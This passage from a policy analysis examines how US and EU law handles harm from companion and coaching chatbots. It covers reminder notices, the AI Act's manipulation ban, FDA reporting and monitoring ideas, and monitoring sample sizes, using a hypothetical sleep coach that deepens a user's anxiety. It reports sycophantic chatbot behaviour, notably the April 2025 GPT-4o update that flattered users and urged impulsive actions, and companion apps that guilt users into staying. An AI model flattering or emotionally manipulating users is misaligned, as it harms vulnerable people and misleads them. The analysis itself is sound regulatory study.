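All the state companion laws in MultiState's comparison require some reminder that the user is talking to AI. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require one every three hours for all users. California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require the three-hour reminder only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require it every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

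Alex Bores, a New York legislator who backed the 2025 law, told WSKG (2025) that reminding users they are talking to an AI interrupts the process of developing feelings for it. This theory is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for or against it. The closest evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found that labelling a reply as coming from an AI did not significantly change the effects of sycophancy. However, they tested a label during short exchanges, not a repeated notice over months.

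A reminder can also be true without addressing the user's false belief. New York's notice must state that the user is not communicating with a human. In Morrin and colleagues' reports, 47 people with delusions believed that the AI was conscious. Such a person can accept the notice and still believe that a conscious machine has chosen him. The notice would help more with someone who thinks a person is typing the replies.

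The reminders are also poorly timed. The heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged about 28 minutes a day, too little to trigger even an hourly reminder. The sleep coach's user comes back every day for eight weeks, and how many notices they get depends on state law.

| Law | When an adult must see a notice | Notices in eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | At the start of use, at most once a day, and every three hours of continuing use | 56, if the coach is an AI companion |
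| Utah | Before first use, after seven days away, or on asking | 1, if the coach is a mental health chatbot |
| California, 2025 | If a reasonable person would think it human | Probably none |

Fifty-six notices would probably help her no more than one, because her relief doesn't depend on believing the coach is human. A notice that she had asked the same question 39 times that day would at least be about her problem, though it might not stop her either. The New York, Utah and California statutes in the table don't require such a notice.

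Reminders are easy to provide and prevent one kind of deception, so there is no strong case for repealing them. The risk is that legislators and companies will treat them as a solution to dependence, when nobody has shown that they solve it.

### The European ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act covers more than therapy and companionship. Marsfeldt and colleagues explain that it sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. Most chatbots are at the "limited" level, where companies must tell users that they are interacting with AI. Chatbots that are medical devices of class IIa or above count as high-risk and face much heavier duties. The top level consists of practices that the Act prohibits, including manipulative ones.

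Article 5 contains the prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025. Breaking them can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As the EU adopted it in 2024, the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) has four elements:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
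3. They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result is significant harm to them or to others, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The Act's preamble adds that a company need not intend the harm, which removes an obstacle that device law leaves in place.

A companion app that makes a user feel guilty for leaving fits the first three elements fairly well. The technique is manipulative, it plays on emotion instead of informing a choice, and the user stays after deciding to leave. Harm is harder to establish, because ten more minutes of chat isn't significant harm. A regulator would have to show that months of these prolonged chats had significantly harmed the user, or were likely to.

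The word "purposefully" is hard to apply to a chatbot that flatters users. If the model learned to flatter because raters rewarded agreement, the developer may never have chosen flattery as a technique. That excuse is weaker if the developer measured the tendency and released the model anyway.

The sleep coach does not meet the first element, because it is hard to call an open, truthful answer to a question a manipulative technique. The coach may well have distorted its user's behaviour and harmed her, but Article 5(1)(a) requires all four elements.

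Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation, even if they use no manipulative technique. The ban applies only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. According to the preamble, this includes harm that accumulates over time, and harm through behaviour usually happens this way.

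The coach's user would need to have one of the vulnerabilities listed in the Act. The Act uses the definition of disability in EU accessibility law, which includes long-term mental impairments, so an anxiety disorder of many years might qualify, but a fear that began eight weeks ago probably would not. Loneliness isn't on the list, and a court would have to decide whether it could be part of a "specific social situation", for which the preamble gives extreme poverty as an example.

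A regulator would also have to show that the coach exploits her anxiety, and answering her question doesn't obviously do that. The case would be stronger if the company had identified its most anxious users, seen that they returned most often, and tuned the coach to bring them back, because it would then be using their dependence. Without such evidence, the ban fits companion chatbots designed to cling to users much better than a coach that is only always available.

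### Vague rules and precise ones

Critics of the newer state laws say companies can't tell what the laws forbid. *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended*, from the Reason Foundation, a policy think tank, objects to subjective standards such as "excessive praise" and warns that companies would have to guess how to comply. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories in New York's 2026 law raise questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Forum's comparison includes a Washington rule that a chatbot may not encourage a minor to withhold information from "trusted adults". The law doesn't define the term, so it might include an adult who is violent toward the child.

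The criticism is largely right, but precise rules can also fall short. A three-hour timer is clear, but most users would never trigger it. The best of these rules prohibit specific behaviour at a moment anyone can observe, such as a goodbye. Flattery isn't tied to such a moment, but a regulator could define it statistically by running a fixed set of conversations and comparing how often a chatbot endorses the user with how often people do. Cheng and colleagues made that kind of comparison across 11 models. A statistical standard would catch a model that agrees with nearly everybody without making a company liable for a single warm sentence.

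Free speech objections are stronger against some rules than others. A short factual notice that a chatbot is AI should be fairly easy to defend. New York's bans on flattery and on outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions depend on what the words express, so they are more vulnerable if courts decide that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Judge Conway left that question open in the Garcia case. Limits on memory, alerts or rewards for returning are safer because they regulate how the product works and interfere less with what it may say. They also address the causes of dependence more directly.

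The last common objection is that people will lose support they value. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada could prematurely deny residents a safe and effective treatment. Therabot's results lend some support to this objection, since a ban on AI therapy also covers carefully tested products. An exception for products with good trial evidence would address much of this concern.

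In May 2026, New York's Business Council complained that the bill would in effect ban minors from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The law bans only certain features, so a company could still offer teenagers a plainer chatbot. But if building the plainer version costs more than teenagers bring in, some companies will shut them out. Checking everyone's age also means collecting more personal information, although New York requires companies to delete it and to offer an age check that either doesn't rely on government ID or lets users stay anonymous.

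### Congress and the courts

Congress could replace the state laws with one national rule, or override them without enacting anything comparable. The Future of Privacy Forum names three federal proposals: the SAFE Bots Act (part of a larger package called the KIDS Act), Senator Hawley's GUARD Act and Senator Husted's CHAT Act. At the end of October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. President Trump has warned the states not to regulate AI, but his warning doesn't repeal their laws, and they have continued to regulate it. According to WashU Law, a Tennessee law on mental health and AI took effect in July 2026, and the chatbot laws of Idaho and Nebraska take effect in July 2027.

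The courts may act before Congress does. The Future of Privacy Forum expects possible challenges based on the First Amendment or federal pre-emption, which could strike down part of a law. The California, Washington and New York statutes include clauses that keep the remaining provisions in force if that happens. Oregon's does not, so a judge who struck down its rules on emotional dependence would have no instruction in the act on whether to keep the crisis protocol.

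## Obligations after a product is on the market

A chatbot can meet every rule at launch and behave differently a month later, because companies keep changing the models behind their products. Harm may also take longer to appear than any pre-launch test lasts. Device law imposes duties after launch, but most begin when somebody notices a problem, and perhaps nobody would notice one with the sleep coach.

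### What a device maker must report

If the FDA had authorised the coach as a treatment for insomnia, the federal rules on adverse event reports (21 CFR Part 803) would give its maker 30 days to tell the agency about any death or serious injury that the coach may have caused or contributed to. The maker would also have to report any malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The deadline would be five working days if the maker had to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

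The rules define a serious injury as one that threatens life, permanently impairs the body, or needs medical treatment to prevent permanent impairment. Growing anxiety and lost friendships probably don't qualify, although a doctor might argue that an anxiety disorder needs treatment to keep it from becoming permanent. A malfunction is a failure to meet specifications or perform as intended, and the coach has performed as intended every night. If its user had been seriously injured, the lack of a malfunction would matter less, because the rules count inadequate design among the ways a device can contribute to an injury.

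Someone would also have to connect the harm to the coach. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report, while the FDA only encourages clinicians, patients and caregivers to do so. The user talks to the coach alone in her bedroom, and she is unlikely to report it because she thinks it gets her through the night. Her friends might suspect the coach, but they can't see how often she asks. The manufacturer has the logs, but its 30 days to report start when an employee becomes aware of a reportable event, which may never happen if nobody reads them. Unlike a laser burn, her anxiety grew over eight weeks, so there is no obvious date to put on the report.

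European rules fit somewhat better. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an "incident" includes an undesirable side effect, so a device can cause one even when it works as intended. The original 2017 text gives manufacturers up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or ten if somebody has died. Under Article 88, which covers trend reporting, they must also tell the authorities about a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents or expected side effects if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. Britain has had broadly similar duties since June 2025.

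Trend reporting suits harm caused by behaviour because no single case has to be serious. But it depends on an increase, so if the coach had made the same share of its users more anxious since its first day on sale, its maker would have no trend to report unless it had predicted a lower rate.

None of these duties applies to the coach as its maker actually sells it, for better sleep.

### Corrections, recalls and planned changes

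If a device maker corrects or removes a product already in use in order to reduce a risk to health, 21 CFR Part 806 gives it ten working days to tell the FDA. A software update can be a correction. Most recalls are voluntary, but the FDA can order one if a device would probably cause serious harm or death.

Whether a company must report a change depends partly on why it made the change. If the maker of a coaching chatbot limited repeated reassurance because it saw in its records that users were getting worse, it would probably be correcting a health risk. If it described the same update as an improvement in conversational style, it could treat the change as routine and not report it. That description would be much easier to defend if the company had never studied the risk.

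Changes made for other reasons may need a new FDA submission unless they fall within a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker has set out the changes, the tests and the expected effects in advance. According to the FDA's 2025 briefing for its advisers, the agency would look at the limits on automatic updates and at how the maker tracks performance and tells users that the device has changed.

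These plans make sense for software that changes several times a year, but how well they protect against harm through behaviour depends on the tests they require. Suppose the coach's plan lets the maker install a new language model if at least 99% of its replies are accurate. A warmer model that soothes users more readily could pass, and the FDA would have agreed to the change in advance.

Many companies build their products on another developer's model, which that developer can change without asking them. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One method, which Innolitics proposed to the agency in 2024, is to rerun the same tests every night. The FDA also raises the idea of a voluntary file in which model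 developers would give it confidential details, including promises to announce updates.

### The GPT-4o update

A chatbot's behaviour can change markedly from one week to the next, as an OpenAI update showed in April 2025. On April 25, the company released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

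OpenAI published a fairly frank explanation a few days later. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Results from the standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test that specifically measured sycophancy, and it relied on the good results and released the update.

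Three days is fast, and a device maker waiting for adverse event reports would hardly have been faster. But the speed owed a lot to how blatant the flattery was, because people posted ridiculous examples online and journalists reported on them. If the update had made ChatGPT agree with users only slightly more often, few people would have noticed, and those who did might have liked it.

If ChatGPT had been a medical device without a change control plan, OpenAI would probably have needed the FDA's permission before releasing the update, which would at least have delayed it. With a plan based on the tests OpenAI was then using, the update would have passed. The company says it now treats problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a launch, much as it treats other safety risks. This is the right change, though device law did not require it.

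Withdrawing a model can also upset the people who depend on it. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days after many of them protested. The users who most need a chatbot corrected may also be the ones a sudden correction hurts most. That would undermine the assumption behind recall procedures that taking a dangerous product away makes its users safer. A gradual change with some explanation could be safer than an overnight switch.

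### What the FDA might ask companies to monitor

The discussion paper's main ideas for monitoring are repeating the premarket exam at intervals, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for drift, a gradual change in the device's inputs, outputs or performance. Innolitics reports that the clinicians would be independent and the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the work.

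Repeating the exam would catch an update like GPT-4o's if the exam measured sycophancy. It would miss the sleep coach's problem unless the exam covered repeated reassurance, because a coach that passed at launch would pass again. Drift monitoring would miss the problem even if it worked perfectly, because the coach's user has changed but its replies have not.

Clinicians who read real conversations are most likely to notice harm from a chatbot's behaviour, but only if their sample includes a month of one user's history rather than only single exchanges from many users.

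In their comment to the FDA for the research institute Data & Society, Singh and colleagues argue that chatbot use complicates the idea of "postmarket performance". They found that people's patterns of dependence on chatbots look very different from those seen with traditional digital health devices. They recommend that the FDA adapt its frameworks to such use, which would require it to monitor what happens to users as well as what the software produces. For the coach, that could mean tracking how often people return with the same worry, whether they can go a night without asking, and whether they still see their friends.

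According to the paper, the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which lobbied for the idea, argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model in one group of people, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

The argument for accepting more uncertainty before a product is sold, in return for monitoring afterwards, is stronger for harm through behaviour than for most other harms. No affordable trial would follow thousands of users for a year on a model that the company will replace within months. But the argument holds only if the monitoring can detect the harm that the premarket study left uncertain. If the coach's maker skipped a long trial and then monitored only the accuracy of single replies, the FDA would have accepted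 the uncertainty without getting the data to resolve it.

The FDA may not go through with it. Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data gathered after a product went on sale to fill some gaps in the evidence, but that the agency has been reluctant to rely on such data. MedTech Dive quotes a lawyer, Kayla Cristales, who expects the FDA to end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

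### Reports from companies, users and researchers

From July 2027, California's companion chatbot law will require operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each operator must state how many times it referred users to a crisis service in the previous year and describe its protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. Operators must measure suicidal thoughts by evidence-based methods and may not include personal information in the report. The office will publish the data.

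The referral count will be hard to interpret. If it doubles, the operator may have more suicidal users, better detection, or just more customers, and the law doesn't require operators to report their total number of users, which would help tell these apart. No number in the report triggers any action. The sleep coach's operator could accurately report zero referrals for its anxious user.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to a person's health, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines of ten days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, including mental health. The Commission has been able to enforce the reporting requirement since August 2026. It could cover the case of a ChatGPT user who became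 psychotic, if OpenAI learned of the case and accepted that its model contributed. It doesn't bind a small company that builds a coach on such a model, so the model's developer might never hear about harm to the coach's users.

Users could report problems themselves if companies made it easy. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* describes a paper, with an author at the University of Oxford, that proposes requiring feedback tools inside the interface of AI health products, so that users wouldn't need to find a government form. However, users' feedback misled OpenAI. The coach's user would give every reply a thumbs-up, so the maker would have to ask her something else, such as whether she worries about her heart more or less than she did a month ago.

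Registries count both people who are well and people who are not. Australia's joint replacement registry found that one type of metal hip was failing unusually often, well before its maker recalled it worldwide in 2010. A chatbot registry could enrol new users and ask about their sleep, anxiety and friendships every few months. This would provide the comparison that the Human Line Project's reports of delusions lack. But an app is much easier to stop using than a hip implant, and the people who drop out may be the ones who did worst.

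Outside researchers could check what companies report if they had access. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask AI companies to promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith. That promise would protect an audit like the one De Freitas and colleagues ran, in which software repeatedly says goodbye to companion apps. To learn what real users do at night, researchers would still need the companies' own records.

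The table compares these schemes.

| Scheme | Who reports | What they measure | What triggers action | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adverse event reports | Mainly the manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, malfunctions | One qualifying event | FDA |
| EU trend reports | Manufacturer | Lesser incidents and side effects | A statistically significant increase | National authorities |
| Repeated exams (FDA idea) | Manufacturer | Scores on the premarket tests | A score below the original threshold | Undecided |
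| Clinician review (FDA idea) | Manufacturer | Samples of real conversations | Undecided | Independent clinicians |
| Drift monitoring (FDA idea) | Manufacturer | Changes in inputs, outputs or performance | A departure from the baseline | Undecided |
| California annual report | Chatbot operator | Crisis referrals and protocols | Nothing | Office of Suicide Prevention publishes the data |
| EU duty for the most capable models | Model developer | Serious incidents | Death or serious harm, among others | AI Office |
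| Feedback inside the app | User | The user's own experience | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |
| Registry | Users who enrol | Health and social contact over time | Worse results than similar products | Researchers |

Only the registry, clinician review and well-designed feedback have much chance of finding the sleep coach's user, and no law requires any of them for a wellness chatbot.

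### How many conversations a company would need to check

Suppose a harmful pattern, such as a chatbot encouraging a delusion, appears in 0.1% of conversations with the old version of a model. The company wants to know whether a new version has doubled the rate to 0.2%. It compares a random sample from each version, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of catching the increase if it is real. The number needed from each version is approximately

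(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998] ÷ (0.002 − 0.001)² ≈ 23,500.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are standard for a 5% false-alarm risk and an 80% chance of detection. ChatGPT users would produce the 47,000 conversations from both versions almost immediately, but reading them at five minutes each would take one clinician about 3,900 hours, or roughly two years of working time.

A company would therefore use software to find the pattern, and the software would make mistakes. Suppose it has the same error rates as the detector in the earlier example of over-attached users, catching 80% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 0.18% of the old version's conversations and 0.26% of the new version's. The flagged rate rises by less than half even though the real rate has doubled, so the company needs a larger sample to be confident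 of the difference.

| How the company finds the pattern | Conversations needed from each version |
|---|---|
| Without any errors | 23,500 |
| Software that catches 80% and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 | 54,000 |
| Software that catches 80% and wrongly flags 1 in 100 | 278,000 |
| Software that catches 80% and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, with clinicians checking every flag | 29,400 |

Combining software with clinicians works best in practice. With 29,400 conversations from each version, the software would flag about 130 in total, which a clinician could read in eleven hours. The table assumes that clinicians always judge the flagged conversations correctly. OpenAI's clinicians disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time, so the number of conversations needed would be somewhat higher.

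Conversations from the same person also tend to resemble each other. If each user contributed ten conversations with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the company would need 1.9 times as many conversations (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 44,700 instead of 23,500.

The sleep coach is harder to monitor because its harmful pattern develops over more than one conversation. The maker would have to compare users over several weeks, so it would need at least 23,500 users on each version instead of 23,500 conversations. A small company may never have that many. It could instead track something more common, such as users asking the same question more than five times in an evening. If a new version doubled that from 1% of users to 2%, about 2,300 users on each version would be enough to detect the change. The software would only have to recognise similar questions and count them, which is much easier than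 judging whether a reply fed a delusion.

Testing a new version of a chatbot against the old one shows whether the new version is worse. The old version might already be harming people, and only a comparison with a different design, or with no chatbot, could reveal that.

### Patients who get a device before authorisation

The FDA is already testing a version of the trade in TEMPO, a pilot that includes the mental health companies Limbic and SonderMind. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* limits participation to devices that do not present a potential for serious risk. The agency expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas of care, one of which covers depression and anxiety. It expects participants to eventually apply for authorisation using the data they collect.

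Before choosing participants, the FDA may ask for safety data, performance goals and a plan for interim reports, for example every six months, on adverse events and new risks. That is a long interval for this kind of harm. The sleep coach's user deteriorated in eight weeks, so she could have been asking about her heart forty times a day for four months before the agency read about her. The supervising clinician would have to notice her decline before the agency did.

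Limbic's design makes repeated reassurance-seeking less likely. Its voice agent phones patients for scheduled sessions, according to Fierce Healthcare, so a patient can't use those calls to ask for reassurance whenever a fear returns. Medicare's new payment scheme also rewards companies for patients' results, so they have less reason to keep people talking than companies that earn money from engagement. SonderMind's app is not for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder, MedTech Dive reports, so good results would provide little evidence about its effect on them.

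Critics could fairly say that the pilot uses patients as test subjects. Companies may ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics board review, and the agency decides case by case. Those rules exist because people in experiments often cannot judge the risks. Patients in the pilot are receiving care as well as providing data, but a person with depression may not distinguish between the two. It would be easy to tell patients plainly that the FDA has not yet established whether the device works.

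Companies that make ordinary chatbots constantly experiment on their users. OpenAI tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o on some users before releasing it to everybody, and no ethics board had to approve the test. Patients in TEMPO at least have a clinician, and the FDA receives the results. A ban on learning from real use would leave wellness chatbots with the same unknown risks and even less information about them. A reasonable compromise would be to start with a few hundred patients, tell them what is uncertain, and agree beforehand on the result that would stop the programme.

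Many device companies are avoiding generative AI until the FDA clarifies its rules. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises such companies, is quoted in MedTech Dive explaining why: "No one really wants to be the guinea pig." Patients might also be reluctant to be among the first to use these products.

### Privacy, cost and legal authority

Monitoring conversations means software, and sometimes people, will read what users wrote in confidence. Some users would hold back if they knew, including people who might have mentioned suicidal thoughts. A company can reduce the intrusion by keeping the count of repeated questions on the user's phone and collecting only totals. Clinicians could read flagged conversations with names removed, although a few weeks of conversations about someone's worries may still identify them. Most chatbot companies already store these conversations, so the additional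 intrusion is often smaller than it sounds. It would be larger for a company that had chosen not to store them.

The objection that monitoring takes too many resources comes mainly from organisations that would have to do it. When the FDA asked in 2025 how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, it received more than 100 comments. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies wanted the agency to use its existing rules. The American Hospital Association, in comments quoted by 24x7, warned against "overly burdensome and resource-intensive" monitoring and against extending it to lower-risk tools.

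The burden of monitoring is a more serious concern for a hospital that runs dozens of AI products than for a chatbot company that already compares versions of its product to see which one users prefer. The company could also measure repeated reassurance in those comparisons, and eleven hours of a clinician's time costs little compared with a premarket trial. Tracking users' anxiety and friendships for months would cost far more, and might be worth requiring only when the cheaper measures show a problem.

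Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) takes a middle position on which devices to monitor. The think tank criticises the FDA for failing to identify which AI devices are prone to problems that premarket review cannot reveal. Concentrating on those devices would save money. Chatbots that people talk to every day about their fears would be an obvious choice, since clinicians know enough about reassurance that they could have predicted the coach's effect on an anxious user.

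It is unclear whether the FDA has the authority to do all this. Lenz thinks the ideas for monitoring after sale may require new legal authority. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts also question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. The FDA can already order makers of certain higher-risk devices to carry out surveillance. It can do so, for example, where a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences or where many children will use the device. The first ground again concerns harm from device failure.

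The FDA could start with individual products. Covington notes that the agency accepted the first change control plans in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. The FDA might similarly authorise one therapy chatbot on condition that its maker track repeated reassurance, which would give later applicants a precedent to follow.

Precedents from device law would not bind a coaching tool that isn't regulated as a device, so Congress or the states would have to create a reporting duty for it. California already requires companion chatbot operators to report every year, but the law limits the report to the items it lists. The legislature would have to amend the law before the state could require operators to report how many users ask the same question repeatedly.
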